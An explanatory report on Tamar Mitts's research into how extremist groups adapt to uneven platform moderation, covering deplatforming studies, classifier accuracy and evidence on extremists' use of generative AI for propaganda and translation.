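# Tamar Mitts on extremist uses of generative AI and what they mean for moderation

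## Who Tamar Mitts is and what she has said about AI

Tamar Mitts is a political scientist at Columbia University who studies how extremist groups use social media and how they respond when platforms remove their content. Princeton University Press published her book, *Safe Havens for Hate: The Challenge of Moderating Online Extremism*, in March 2025. In her work on this subject, she discusses AI mainly as software that platforms use to scan posts and pick out those likely to break the rules. Extremists can now also use AI to write, translate or illustrate propaganda, but Mitts did not address that use in her clearest public statement about AI, from May 2025.

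According to her July 2025 CV (*Tamar Mitts*, Columbia University), Mitts completed her doctorate at Columbia in 2017, taught for a year at the University of Michigan and returned to Columbia in 2018, where she became an associate professor in 2025. She works at the School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA) and belongs to the Data Science Institute and the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies. Her early papers focus more on radicalisation than on platforms. One from 2019 is about anti-Muslim hostility and support for the Islamic State in the West, and two from 2022 deal with Islamic State propaganda and with programmes to counter violent extremism.

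Moderation then became the main subject of Mitts's work. In 2022 she, Nilima Pisharody and Jacob Shapiro published a paper on how the removal of anti-vaccine content affected discussion on social media. The same year she and Jack Snyder wrote a *Washington Post* article headlined "When Twitter Suspends Users, their Views Get More Extreme". In 2023 she, Shapiro, Cody Buntain and Martin Innes published a paper on reactions across several platforms to the deplatforming (removal of users and groups) that followed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

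*Safe Havens for Hate* takes that cross-platform view much further. Its data cover 114 militant and hate organisations and 67 platforms, according to *Whack-a-Mole No More*, a review of the book by Olaizola Rosenblat (2025). Mitts argues that differences between platforms' rules leave extremist groups places to organise and recruit. In *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem*, an interview for SIPA's magazine (Wang, 2025), she said the book was prompted by noticing how consistently such movements adapted to the companies' efforts against them.

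Mitts offers three definitions of extremism in the book. One covers any set of beliefs far from those of the majority. Wang suggested that this could include minority opinions, and Mitts agreed. She said she uses the broad definition because governments and companies, whose behaviour she studies, often rely on it, though the definition they use most often ties extremism to calls for physical harm against people or property.

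### Moderation, classifiers, hashes and generative AI

Content moderation means a platform's rules on what users may post and how it enforces them. If a platform forbids praise for terrorist attacks and a user uploads a clip celebrating a shooting, the company can delete the clip, suspend the account, or leave the clip up but stop recommending it. Another company with a narrower rule can leave the clip alone. American law largely permits either choice. On CNN's *FBI Director, in Unusual Move, Reveals New Evidence in Kirk Case* (2025), broadcast five days after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed, Mitts connected this freedom with Section 230, the US statute that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post and for what they take down.

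No company can have people read everything, so platforms automate much of the search. A classifier is a program that engineers train on posts people have labelled, for instance as "incitement" or "not incitement". It gives each new post a score that estimates how likely the post is to break the rule. The platform might delete posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest alone.

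Even a good classifier makes many mistakes at this scale. In a hypothetical example, 1 post in 1,000 breaks the rule, and the classifier catches 95% of those posts but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million posts, it catches 950 of the 1,000 offending ones and flags 9,990 harmless ones. It classifies about 99% of all posts correctly, yet more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. The same problem arises wherever the content being looked for is rare. Raising the score needed for a flag spares more innocent users but leaves more of the offending posts online.

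Companies have tended to advertise AI's share of the content they remove instead. AEI's *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, telling a congressional hearing in March 2021 that AI was responsible for more than 95% of the hate speech the company took down and had identified 98 or 99% of the terrorist content it took down. These figures don't show how much Facebook missed or how much it removed by mistake.

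Hash matching is a narrower technique, for files that somebody has already identified. A program reduces an image or video to a short string of characters, called a hash. If a moderator confirms that a file is an Islamic State execution video, the platform stores its hash and checks every later upload against it. Some kinds of hash still match after a user crops or compresses the file. Companies can also share hashes without sharing the videos, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body at which Mitts gave a presentation in 2018, runs a shared database of them. Hash matching detects only copies of known files, so platforms rely on classifiers, reviewers and users' reports to detect new videos.

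Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) uses the term to include large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A user can paste in a long speech and, within seconds, get an Indonesian version cut to the length of a caption. People also call the classifier "AI", which makes it easy to misread remarks about either. The classifier takes in a post and returns a score rather than something a user can post.

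### Where AI appears in her work

Mitts used AI as a research method before she studied it as a political issue. Columbia News' *Tamar Mitts* describes her as a political scientist who applies data science and machine learning to conflict and political violence. She has taught a course called Text as Data at Columbia since 2020 and sat on SIPA's Generative AI Committee in the 2023–24 academic year.

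Mitts wrote her first paper about AI, *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (2024), with Shir Raviv, who studies public attitudes to AI and how governments might regulate it. Raviv was then a postdoctoral researcher at Columbia's Data Science Institute and is now an assistant professor at Tel Aviv University. The paper begins with a systematic analysis of how US media covered the development of AI and how elites talk about it to the public. Mitts and Raviv then run a preregistered experiment within a representative US survey. Respondents receive messages about AI on one of three themes: racial bias in automated decisions, automation in the labour market, and the social effects of large language models. The researchers randomly vary the content and source of the messages, then measure support for policies that regulate AI.

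Because the messages are assigned at random, a difference in support between groups can be attributed to the message or the messenger. The design is therefore a sensible way to test whether AI regulation is becoming a partisan issue, a possibility the two authors raise. Their abstract gives no results, and Mitts still listed the study as a working paper in July 2025. Extremism is not among the three themes.

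A second project with Raviv, "Mitigating Human Vulnerability to AI-Generated Disinformation", is closer to this report's subject. Mitts's CV lists it as work in progress. Columbia Engineering's *Cyber NYC Initiative* page, which covers research awards partly funded by Google, describes a 2024–25 project of hers whose title differs by one word ("Misinformation" for "Disinformation"), so the two are very probably the same work. The plan is for Mitts to collect systematic data on the use of generative AI in disinformation campaigns (organised efforts to spread falsehoods on purpose) and to test remedies in different contexts and on different types of information. The remedy the page names is watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that people or software can recognise it later.

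Columbia Engineering gives no findings for the project, and any findings would bear only partly on extremist groups. These groups run disinformation campaigns, but so do governments and companies, and studying what makes an audience vulnerable to false content is different from studying how a banned organisation keeps its accounts active.

The grant most relevant to this topic comes from the US Department of Defense's Minerva programme, which funds social science. It supports Mitts, Innes and Shapiro from 2024 to 2027 to study influence campaigns by adversaries. According to the Saltzman Institute's *Tamar Mitts Awarded Department of Defense Minerva Grant*, the research at Columbia will examine how these campaigns are evolving, whether they affect politics much, and "which platform and AI company policies make life harder for them". The last question covers both the companies that host posts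 and the companies that build AI models, since either might be able to obstruct a campaign. No other description of her research links the two so directly. This shows that Mitts thinks the question is worth asking, but it concerns adversary influence campaigns, and her answer is still open.

Mitts's direct statement on AI came in her interview with Wang on 15 May 2025. Wang asked her to describe technological solutions, "such as AI or machine learning", that platforms use to detect and remove extremist content. Mitts replied that automation had been central to moderation from the start because the volume of material was huge. She said the most common tools were classifiers, which either detect content automatically or flag it for a person to review. She added that "classifiers are never perfect, and their errors can sometimes lead to backlash", which was especially likely when users felt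 that a platform had wrongly removed their posts or unfairly suspended their accounts.

Two details in this short, uncontroversial answer connect with the rest of her work. She described classifiers as finding the content that *platforms define* as harmful. Two companies could therefore run equally accurate software and still remove quite different things because their rules differ, so better detection alone would not close the gaps between platforms that her book is about. She also mentioned the backlash from users who lose their accounts by mistake. For a company this is a customer-service problem, but wrongful suspensions could matter a good deal more to Mitts, whose *Washington Post* article linked suspension from Twitter with more extreme views, although she did not make that connection in the interview.

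In the same conversation, she also recommended better tools and more support for small platforms, and mentioned ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), an initiative that gives platforms free detection software. Asked about her next project, she highlighted research on how armed actors use social media and other digital tools in wartime, and did not mention AI. Her CV lists a new course for autumn 2025, Democracy and Democratic Erosion in the AI Era, and a presentation that year at a Columbia workshop on AI security and governance.

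### Extremists' own use of generative AI

Mitts says nothing about extremists using generative AI in either the interview with Wang or the CNN interview of 15 September 2025, though the latter would have been a natural place to raise it. The CNN presenter asked her how extremists recruit online, how anyone could moderate platforms as different as Facebook and Discord (a chat service organised into separate communities), and where free speech ends. When news broke during the interview that the suspect in Kirk's killing had reportedly confessed to friends on Discord, she answered a further question about that. Her four answers were about communities, inconsistent rules and the need to look at many platforms at once. Her only reference to technology was to the growing supply of "tooling" that platforms can use to share resources and policies.

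Her other broadcast interviews of 2025 seem to have been similar. Texas Public Radio's *The persistent threat of online hate* (2025), for a programme of 4 March, introduces the discussion with coded language, rebranded groups and recommendation algorithms. KERA's *Where violent extremists gather online* (2025), from 10 June, describes a conversation about why moderation is not working as intended. New Books Network's summary of *Tamar Mitts, "Safe Havens for Hate"*, an interview dated 31 October, covers the book's argument about differing standards. None of these descriptions mentions AI, but each is only a few paragraphs long and the KERA episode runs to 47 minutes, so she may well have mentioned it on air.

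Mitts's book seems unlikely to discuss generative AI at length. Its contents page lists chapters on regulation, migration between platforms, recruitment, changes in messaging and convergence in moderation, and no chapter title refers to AI. Any passage on the subject is most likely in the conclusion, "The Future of Online Harms", which is at most 13 pages long. Olaizola Rosenblat's review complains that the conclusion spends just two paragraphs on possible responses to the problem, and mentions no discussion of generative AI anywhere in the book. Reviews can leave things out, but this one pays close attention to the book's gaps and future uses, so it would probably have mentioned a substantial treatment of AI.

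Nothing from 2026 changes this either. The media list on her faculty page, Columbia SIPA's *Tamar Mitts*, runs to April 2026, and the new study on it, in *Science Advances*, is about how college students set the limits of free speech on campus.

Mitts has a developed account of how extremists deal with moderation, has commented briefly in public on the software that platforms use to detect them, and is researching AI and influence campaigns. Her account covers where groups choose to post and how they fit a message to each platform's rules. Generative AI affects an earlier step, making the message and its variants. What does her account of moderation imply when extremists can do this with little effort?

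## Uneven moderation and how extremists adapt to it

Mitts told Wang that the most interesting pattern in her data was how similarly groups responded to restrictions, whatever their ideology, culture or region. She attributes this to their shared environment, in which governments press some platforms harder than others, companies write different rules, and there is little coordination between them. Groups with little else in common, such as the Taliban and the Proud Boys, an American far-right group, therefore have the same gaps in moderation open to them.

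Mitts defines a platform's moderation threshold as the amount of harmful content it tolerates, and measures it by counting the categories of content its written rules prohibit. A platform that forbids incitement, hate speech and praise for terrorism counts as stricter than one that forbids only incitement. A safe haven is a platform whose rules are loose enough for a group to organise and recruit there after stricter platforms have acted against it. Digital resilience is a group's ability to stay active and reach people despite moderation. It depends on all the group's platforms together, so losing a Facebook page does limited damage if followers know where to look on Telegram. Featherman (2025), in *Why Propaganda, Hate and Political Extremism Thrive in the Attention Economy*, quotes Mitts's view that extremist organisations succeed through "their ability to operate across many platforms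 in parallel".

She uses data on the 114 organisations to trace where they are active, and case studies of the Islamic State, the Proud Boys, the Taliban and the American conspiracy movement QAnon to describe in more detail what they do there.

### Why platforms' rules differ

Regulators concentrate on the largest companies. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on "very large online platforms", and one of Mitts's main examples of a gap is Telegram, which has come close to that designation but avoided it. In an article with Jack Snyder, Mitts pointed to a bill in the US Congress that would set up a commission to regulate digital platforms but exempt small ones. They also discussed a Texas law that covers only platforms with more than 50 million US users. It lets Texans sue if they believe a platform censored their posts for ideological reasons, which pushes large platforms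 to remove less, so regulating by size doesn't always make the largest platforms the strictest.

Olaizola Rosenblat objects that Mitts divides laws too simply into those that treat all platforms equally and those that target the largest. The UK's Online Safety Act covers online games, dating apps and messaging services. ISD's *Addressing Illegal Harms on Small and Emerging Platforms* (2025) cites an estimate by Ofcom, the British regulator, that the act probably covers more than 100,000 services in the UK. But ISD also says that both the British and the EU regimes treat the size of a platform's user base as a decisive reason for imposing the heaviest obligations. The objection is right that small forums have duties under British law, but large platforms still face more pressure, and Mitts's argument depends on that difference.

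Olaizola Rosenblat's criticism of the threshold measure is more serious. A company can prohibit many things and enforce few of those rules, and Mitts concedes in the book that enforcement often departs from stated policy. X is an obvious example. In the *TIME* essay *Why the Fight Against Online Extremism Keeps Failing*, Mitts describes how the company cut its trust-and-safety teams, reinstated banned extremist accounts and relaxed enforcement against hateful content under Elon Musk. A count of prohibited categories would miss these changes, even though extremists presumably care more about what happens to their posts than about the written rules.

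Results based on the count are therefore least reliable for platforms with long rule books and weak enforcement. The criticism applies less to her work on users whom Twitter suspended, because there she observed enforcement directly.

### Choosing between tolerance and reach

Mitts argues that groups choose a platform by weighing authenticity, the ability to post their violent or hateful material as they want it to appear, against impact, which she mostly equates with audience size. The most permissive site may have hardly any users, while the largest may delete most of what the group posts.

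Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off between reaching a large audience and posting freely. Platform A has an audience of 100 and accepts 10% of a group's posts. Platform B has an audience of 20 and accepts 80%. Platform C has an audience of 1 and accepts everything. Multiplying audience by acceptance gives 10 for A, 16 for B and 1 for C, so the group prefers B, although A is larger and C is more lenient. Multiplication is only a simple way to combine the two aims, and a group that cared mostly about posting without restraint might still choose C.

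In practice, groups can use all three. Mitts told Wang that they organise and mobilise on smaller platforms with weaker enforcement, and still use Facebook, X or YouTube to reach a larger audience with more innocuous material.

A group that survives a ban can still lose much of its reach. The British far-right group Britain First had 1.8 million followers on Facebook before the platform removed it in March 2018. It then had only 12,000, less than 1% as many, on Gab, a lightly moderated site popular with the American far right. *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* (Buntain, Innes and colleagues, 2023) cites these figures from earlier research. The group also used Telegram, so its Gab followers weren't its whole remaining audience.

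Olaizola Rosenblat argues that the trade-off sometimes disappears. X under Musk offers both a large audience and relatively lenient moderation, and she says much the same of Telegram. In the example, if A begins to accept 20% of the group's posts, its product rises to 20 and the group prefers A to B. The reasoning about how groups choose still works, and it predicts that they will return to a large platform that relaxes its rules, but the assumption that large platforms are strict no longer holds. Mitts makes a similar point in her *TIME* essay, warning that looser rules at X and Meta give extremists back their access to mainstream audiences.

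Audience size is also a crude measure of what a platform offers. Mitts notes in the book that encryption and privacy mattered when the Islamic State moved from Twitter to Telegram, but Olaizola Rosenblat finds that Mitts's broader conclusions leave such features out. The data also omit WhatsApp and gaming platforms. A gaming service can combine a large audience with live voice chat between strangers, which a recruiter might value more than a public page with many followers. Mitts's findings can still describe public-facing social media, but they can't show whether a group that goes quiet there has declined or moved into private chats.

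In late 2022, users linked to the Terrorgram Collective, a white supremacist network, began moving from Telegram to TamTam, another messaging app, to avoid having their content taken down. TamTam then removed more than a dozen of the network's channels, although it did not belong to GIFCT, the hash-sharing forum. Stabile (2025), in *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*, presents this as a counterexample to the usual spillover and suggests studying how close monitoring and public pressure can limit such spillover.

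As Mitts's account predicts, the users left a platform that was removing their posts for one they expected to be more lenient. The new platform then stopped being a haven. If platform B cut its acceptance from 80% to 10%, its product would fall from 16 to 2. One episode can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a small platform need not stay lenient. It also complicates the description of Telegram as a place of limited moderation, because these users were leaving Telegram to escape takedowns.

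Some evidence from inside a group supports the idea that extremists are resilient. *Resistance is Far-Right from Futile* analyses 69 conversations about bans in the encrypted chatrooms of The Base, a far-right extremist group, between 2018 and 2020. The bans disrupted the group but also led members to work together on new ways to keep going.

### What happened to users whom Twitter suspended

Mitts also argues that bans help extremists recruit. People who feel censored by a large platform take that grievance to smaller ones, where extremists use it to rally support. Her main evidence comes from people who had accounts on both Twitter and Gab.

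In the working paper *Banned*, Mitts (2021) matched screen names across Gab and Twitter and found 30,444 Gab users with active Twitter accounts. Twitter suspended 2,200 of these users between September 2020 and February 2021, of whom 745 were actively posting on Gab during the study. Research assistants labelled 124,000 posts, and Mitts used the labels to train classifiers that scored the remaining posts on a hate-speech index from 0 to 10.

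In the 90 days after suspension, the users' average score on Gab was about 17% higher than before (roughly 3.08, up from 2.62). Gab as a whole was becoming more hateful during those months, so Mitts also subtracted the change among users whom Twitter had not suspended, whose scores rose by 0.30 over the same period. The general trend therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the 17% increase, and the remaining difference at 90 days is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

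The result is stronger over shorter periods and with a closer comparison. When Mitts paired each suspended user with someone who had posted similar amounts of hate on Gab, the suspended users' scores rose 0.45 points more than their matches' scores in the first 30 days. The difference was statistically significant from one week to two months after suspension, but not in the first two days. She suggests that people may radicalise after spending time in networks that promote hateful content, although she did not test this or any other mechanism.

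A suspension can be treated as the cause only if its timing was unrelated to whatever else was changing in the user's life. Mitts argues that Twitter enforced its rules erratically, and she found no clear rise in hateful tweets in the two months before suspension. That rules out the explanation that Twitter suspended users because they were already becoming more hateful. But suspensions peaked in late September 2020 and early January 2021, when Twitter was acting against QAnon and then against accounts that had promoted the attack on the Capitol. Committed supporters of QAnon or the attack were more likely to lose their accounts, and they may have been getting angrier in those weeks for reasons unrelated to suspension. Pairing users by their earlier hate speech removes only part of that difference.

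The article with Snyder reports a stronger result from a later version of the study. It compares 762 suspended users with people who had posted about as often, with similar amounts of hateful content and a similar reach. After suspension, the first group posted more than three times as many hateful posts on Gab, while the comparison group did not change. The suspended users were also more than twice as likely to express frustration with content moderation and anger at Twitter.

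The threefold rise and the 17% rise are compatible because they measure different things. The 17% figure, from 2021, is based on an average score, while the later threefold figure is based on a count of posts containing keywords associated with hate speech and white supremacy. Someone who loses a Twitter account and spends the extra time on Gab can post three times as many hateful messages without any change in tone. One suspended user quoted in the working paper wrote, "I joined Gab a while back but haven't used it much", and expected to use it more. The threefold rise probably reflects, in part, users moving their activity from Twitter to Gab.

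Stabile reports that, in the version in *Safe Havens for Hate*, suspended users were also significantly more likely to engage with content from the Oath Keepers, a US militia group. This is the finding most closely related to recruitment. In the article with Snyder, Mitts measured contact with hate groups by how often users mentioned the groups' Gab handles. Mentioning a militia is far from joining it, but it could give its recruiters someone to reply to.

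The classifiers were weaker than the working paper suggests. It reports an F1 score of 0.97 for hateful language. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful posts that the program finds. Buntain and colleagues, including Mitts, later used the same type of classifier, trained on the same labelled sample, and reported an F1 of 0.46. Precision was 0.44, so more than half of the posts flagged as hateful were not. Both papers report an overall accuracy of 0.94. The earlier F1 is probably the score for recognising harmless posts. If about 5% of posts are hateful, a classifier with the later scores would have an F1 of about 0.97 for the harmless posts.

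Random errors of this kind would tend to obscure a real difference between groups, but a systematic error could create a false one. The words that best predicted white supremacist content included "trump" and "america", so users who merely posted more about politics after a ban might have looked more extreme.

### The bans after January 6

The attack on the Capitol led to bans on a much larger scale. Facebook removed more than 20,000 groups and pages, Twitter suspended more than 70,000 accounts, and Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network where Trump supporters had gathered. Buntain and colleagues examined 17.5 million Gab posts from September 2020 to April 2021, along with data from Twitter, Reddit, Facebook and Google searches.

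Gab's daily posts in the sample rose from about 58,000 in the month before the attack to about 129,000 in the month after, then fell to about 74,000 by April. Hate speech on Gab increased and remained high. On Twitter, the share of posts containing hate-speech terms was 6.9% before the attack, rose by more than half in the week of the attack, and later was not significantly different, statistically, from its earlier level. Reddit had a smaller spike and also returned to normal. Some of the posts counted as hate speech were probably condemning it, since a keyword search matches both.

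Users also advertised their new addresses before or while they moved. On Facebook, public posts that mentioned the video site Rumble along with words such as "Trump" or "Capitol" peaked at more than 1,100 on 13 January. Many people who posted about moving to Rumble told their followers where to find them, a simple way to bring an audience to a new platform.

The study describes what happened but doesn't isolate the effect of the bans, as its authors say. The attack, the news coverage and the change of president could all have affected what people posted. Total figures for Gab also can't show whether its existing users became more hateful or newcomers brought the hatred with them. Mitts's earlier study did follow individuals, but all of them already had Gab accounts. The University of Maryland's *GEIS Publishes New Study on Post–January 6 Deplatforming and Political Polarization* lists reliance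 on aggregate data and a focus on users already on alternative platforms as common limits of earlier research on these bans.

People who never take up an alternative are therefore easy to overlook. Even in Mitts's sample, about two-thirds of the users Twitter suspended were not active on Gab during the study. For them, and for everyone who stopped seeing their tweets, the ban may simply have reduced the spread of extremist material. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) studied a panel of more than 500,000 active Twitter users and found that the bans limited how far misinformation spread. Misinformation is different from extremism, but the result is a good reason not to judge the bans by activity on Gab alone.

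Closing an entire haven had a less encouraging result. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* uses panels of 112,705 people and finds that other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble, prospered while Parler was offline. Together, these studies support Mitts's claim that activity moves between platforms. They offer less support for the claim that bans make people more extreme, and none shows a net increase in extremism across the internet. Buntain has warned against using the January 6 study to argue that moderation is wrong, according to PsyPost's *Study Sheds Light on How Deplatforming After the Jan. 6 Riot*.

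### Milder messages where rules are strict

Groups that want to stay on a strictly moderated platform can tone down their posts there. In her *TIME* essay, Mitts describes these posts as "perhaps hateful, but not quite hateful enough to trigger mass takedowns". The groups post the more violent version on fringe sites or encrypted apps.

QAnon's use of #SaveTheChildren is Mitts's best-known example of message adaptation. In 2020, QAnon supporters took over the hashtag from a legitimate campaign against child trafficking and attached it to their claim that liberal elites ran a global trafficking ring. Blocking the hashtag would also have silenced people sincerely concerned about children. According to Featherman, it brought QAnon a surge in membership when the movement was facing both platform bans and waning support. Waning support would have been a reason to look for a more popular cause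 even without the bans. The episode is therefore good evidence that a milder message can get past moderation and win recruits, but weaker evidence that moderation prompted the change in message.

Mitts finds that the Taliban shifted their content from violence towards governance and civilian affairs, which made it more acceptable to strict platforms. But the Taliban have governed Afghanistan since August 2021, so they may post about administration because they run the country, rather than to avoid moderation.

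Islamic State supporters hid propaganda inside content taken from other sources, and added digital noise to text and images to confuse large platforms' moderation software. These methods are harder to explain as anything but a response to moderation, since no one would distort their own propaganda this way to make it more appealing.

In the three-platform example, a group that rewrites its posts so that A accepts 30% of them instead of 10% raises A's product from 10 to 30, well above B's 16. But its largest audience then sees a weaker or more disguised version of its beliefs. The group must also make each version and replace it when moderators catch on, though generative AI could reduce that work.

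## What generative AI changes in propaganda, translation and recruitment

Mitts's work on QAnon and the Islamic State shows that groups already fit their messages to each platform's rules. If generative AI makes the adapted versions easier to produce, and platforms continue to differ in what they catch, extremists should be able to exploit the gaps between platforms more. This inference applies Mitts's account but is not her claim, and her evidence supports only the premise that groups adapt their messages. Whether the other two premises hold depends on what extremists have done with AI so far and on how platforms have responded.

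### Propaganda and imagery

Most documented cases are propaganda. Baele's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* lists fake neo-Nazi images on Telegram, al-Qaeda posters, racist memes on the message board 4chan and synthetic jihadist songs. Baele calls extremists' uses of generative AI "sporadic and disjointed" and sees no coherent strategy behind them yet.

Islamic State Khorasan, the group's Afghan branch, has been among the more organised users of generative AI. Bolpagni (2025), in *AI-powered Translation*, reports that it issued AI-powered courses for propagandists in 2023. In March 2024, after the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall, a news bulletin with AI-generated characters appeared on a chat server that Islamic State supporters use. On 17 May, Islamic State Khorasan released an AI-generated bulletin claiming responsibility for an attack on a market in Bamiyan, Afghanistan. Another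 AI video later that month announced a bombing in Kandahar.

With generative AI, a group can make such a bulletin without a studio or a presenter willing to appear on camera. But the Bamiyan bulletin openly claimed a terrorist attack, so a strict platform had as much reason to remove it as any older video with the same message.

There is less evidence of AI-assisted tailoring. BISI's *ISIS’s Adoption of Generative AI Tools*, a think-tank briefing, cites 2024 research by Meili Criezis, a doctoral student at American University, on AI images that obscured the Islamic State's flags and guns to get past filters on Instagram and Facebook. BISI attributes the images to the group, whereas Baele, also citing Criezis, attributes such images to the group's online enthusiasts. In ISD's *Extremists are using AI to build propaganda — and plan attacks* (2026), the researcher Moustafa Ayad says Islamic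 State media have published guidelines on using AI for everything from memes and TikTok dance videos to compiling propaganda. The dance videos suggest an effort to suit a particular platform, though it is unclear from the guidelines how many supporters follow them.

Some material doesn't need softening because it already breaks few rules. ISD found that anti-migrant activists used AI to make eye-catching posters for protests in Belfast that later turned into riots. A platform that bans incitement could still allow a poster that gives the time and place of a march.

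In *Re-generating hate*, Crichton and Torres (2026) collected far-right extremist images from Telegram and X linked to the 2023 Dublin riots and the 2024 unrest over the Southport stabbings in England. They converted the images into text prompts and used commercial models to generate new pictures from them. The models often removed the most explicit markers but kept the underlying bias or expressed it in another way.

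If an original shows menacing, dark-skinned men facing a crowd under a neo-Nazi symbol, the new version might drop the symbol but keep the menacing men. A classifier that looks for symbols would be less likely to flag it, but a sympathetic viewer would still understand the message. The model's safeguards would then have done some of the softening that propagandists used to do by hand.

Crichton and Torres argue that the bias comes from the models, whose training and visual style suit far-right imagery. It could also come from the prompts, since a prompt that describes a racist picture can produce another racist picture. Either way, the new picture looks milder than the original. Their experiment covers what the models produce but not whether Facebook or X would leave the pictures online.

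### What platforms removed

CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) measures removal. CyberWell is a nonprofit that presses platforms to enforce their rules against antisemitism. Its analysts searched five platforms with keywords and detection software, then checked by hand that each post was antisemitic and AI-generated. They confirmed 307 posts from January 2025 to February 2026, all but five from June 2025 onwards. The posts had 30.3 million views.

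| Platform | Posts | Removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88.2% |
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | 115 | 77 | 67% |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28.1% |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| All | 307 | 195 | 63.5% |

*Post counts calculated from the percentages in CyberWell.*

The premise that platforms differ in what they catch looks sound, although the figure for X is based on only 25 posts. The comparison between TikTok and YouTube is better supported. CyberWell suggests that TikTok and Meta remove more because their policies address AI content more explicitly.

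Meta, TikTok and YouTube recognise CyberWell as a trusted flagger, so it reports posts to three of the four companies whose removals it measures. Its reports could have widened the gap in removals between those companies and X, though they don't readily explain why YouTube removed so little.

Milder posts were more likely to stay online. Platforms removed 87.3% of the posts that explicitly glorified, justified or called for violence against Jews, which made up about a third of the sample. This implies that they removed about 52% of the rest. The posts still online mostly relied on stereotypes, mockery and coded language. Such a pattern would make it worthwhile to soften a message, but CyberWell studied individual posts rather than extremist organisations, and its data don't show that anyone did so to keep a post online.

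The figures also don't suggest that AI-generated posts are much harder to remove than other posts. CyberWell's annual report for 2025 found a removal rate of 52.5% for antisemitic content in general, compared with 63.5% for AI content. Most of that gap is due to X, which supplied 37% of the general sample but only 8% of the AI sample. Without X, the rates are about 66% and 67%. The AI posts were more often violent, which should have raised their removal rate, so AI-generated posts may still be slightly harder to remove.

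Removal can also come too late to keep propaganda from reaching a large audience. Violent posts drew about a third of all views and 41% of likes, comments and shares, even though platforms eventually took most of them down.

### When a milder version is worth making

In the three-platform example, softening posts raised the largest platform, A, from a score of 10 to 30, compared with 16 for B. That assumed a softened post was worth as much to the group as an original. Suppose AI does the softening and the softened posts are worth less. The posts that A would have accepted anyway still contribute 10. If softened posts are worth half as much as originals, they add 10, so A scores 20 and beats B. If they are worth a quarter as much, they add 5, so A scores 15 and falls just short of B. A and B tie when a softened post keeps 30% of the original's value.

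The group could have softened its posts by hand. Suppose the labour this takes subtracts 5 points from A's value to the group. If softened posts keep half their value, A then nets 15 and the group stays with B. If AI reduces the deduction to 1 point, A nets 19 and the group switches. But if softened posts keep only a quarter of their value, B stays ahead even when rewriting takes no labour. Easier tailoring changes the decision only where labour was the obstacle. That is more likely for a small group without designers or translators than for the Islamic State, which was producing polished magazines and videos years before ChatGPT.

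Posts that are easy to make with AI still need an audience. In CyberWell's sample, one Instagram user made 5.5% of the posts (about 17) and drew 18.6% of the views. An AI-generated song by a single creator spread across all the major platforms. Other propagandists can use the same tools and get far less attention, and the more they post, the more they compete with one another.

Baele sets out two opposed diagnoses, which he deliberately exaggerates to sharpen the contrast. In the alarming one, AI lets extremists produce more content in more languages at lower cost, reinforce their followers' views with chatbots, and blackmail and harass people in new ways. He quotes his own warning from 2022 that "the cost of creating such content is about to plummet". In the reassuring one, governments legislate, companies protect their products, and AI helps detect extremist material. Extremists also have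 reasons to limit their use of AI. A cleric or jihadist leader who wants to seem authentic could lose standing if followers learn that software wrote his words, and Islamist forums debate which AI tools their religion permits.

The point about authenticity matters to the example because an AI-made post could be worth less than the 30% at which A and B tie. Baele thinks both diagnoses depend on an exaggerated story of an AI revolution. He instead expects extremists and states to escalate in response to each other, leaving both with greater capabilities. Extremists adopt the technology, states respond with their own AI, more surveillance and wider criminal laws, and extremists adapt again.

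CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be cumulative rather than revolutionary, and the evidence on propaganda supports a similarly modest version of the argument drawn from Mitts's account. Propaganda has become cheaper to produce, and platforms remove very different shares of AI content. The evidence is weaker that anyone uses AI to tailor messages to get past a particular platform's moderation, and the clearest case is still the set of images that Criezis studied.

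### Translation and cloned voices

Extremist groups used to depend on the few people who could translate their propaganda. RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit* gives the example of Aman Abdurrahman, the founder of a pro-Islamic State group in Indonesia, who became known by translating Arabic jihadist works into Indonesian while in prison. Software can now do much of that work. RSIS also cites Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks terrorist use of the internet, as finding that an Islamic State outlet appeared to have used AI to transcribe and translate its August 2023 announcement of a new leader.

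Bolpagni describes a later case, in which a user of the pro-Islamic State server shared a video on 6 May 2025 of a narrator reading in Arabic from an editorial in the group's weekly newsletter. The producer had used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text software, to transcribe the reading, translate it into English and create subtitles. Whisper is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without OpenAI's supervision. Another user praised the quality of the translation the same day.

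The server had more than 10,800 users, but Islamic State supporters host it themselves, so the video faced no outside moderation and didn't have to be tailored to get past it. Bolpagni suggests that such videos could spread easily on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but this is a forecast.

An English version might also be removed more often there. Bolpagni observes that platforms are less likely to remove Islamic State propaganda in Arabic than in English, and points to a shortage of Arabic-speaking moderators and of training data in Arabic dialects. A supporter who translates a speech into English therefore gains a larger audience but faces stricter enforcement. Mitts describes the same trade-off between reach and tolerance across platforms, but here it arises between two languages on one platform. Her count of prohibited categories would not capture this difference, since the written rules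 can be identical in both languages.

AI translation could instead help a group post in languages that moderators neglect, which would exploit the gap more directly. But Whisper handles less common languages poorly.

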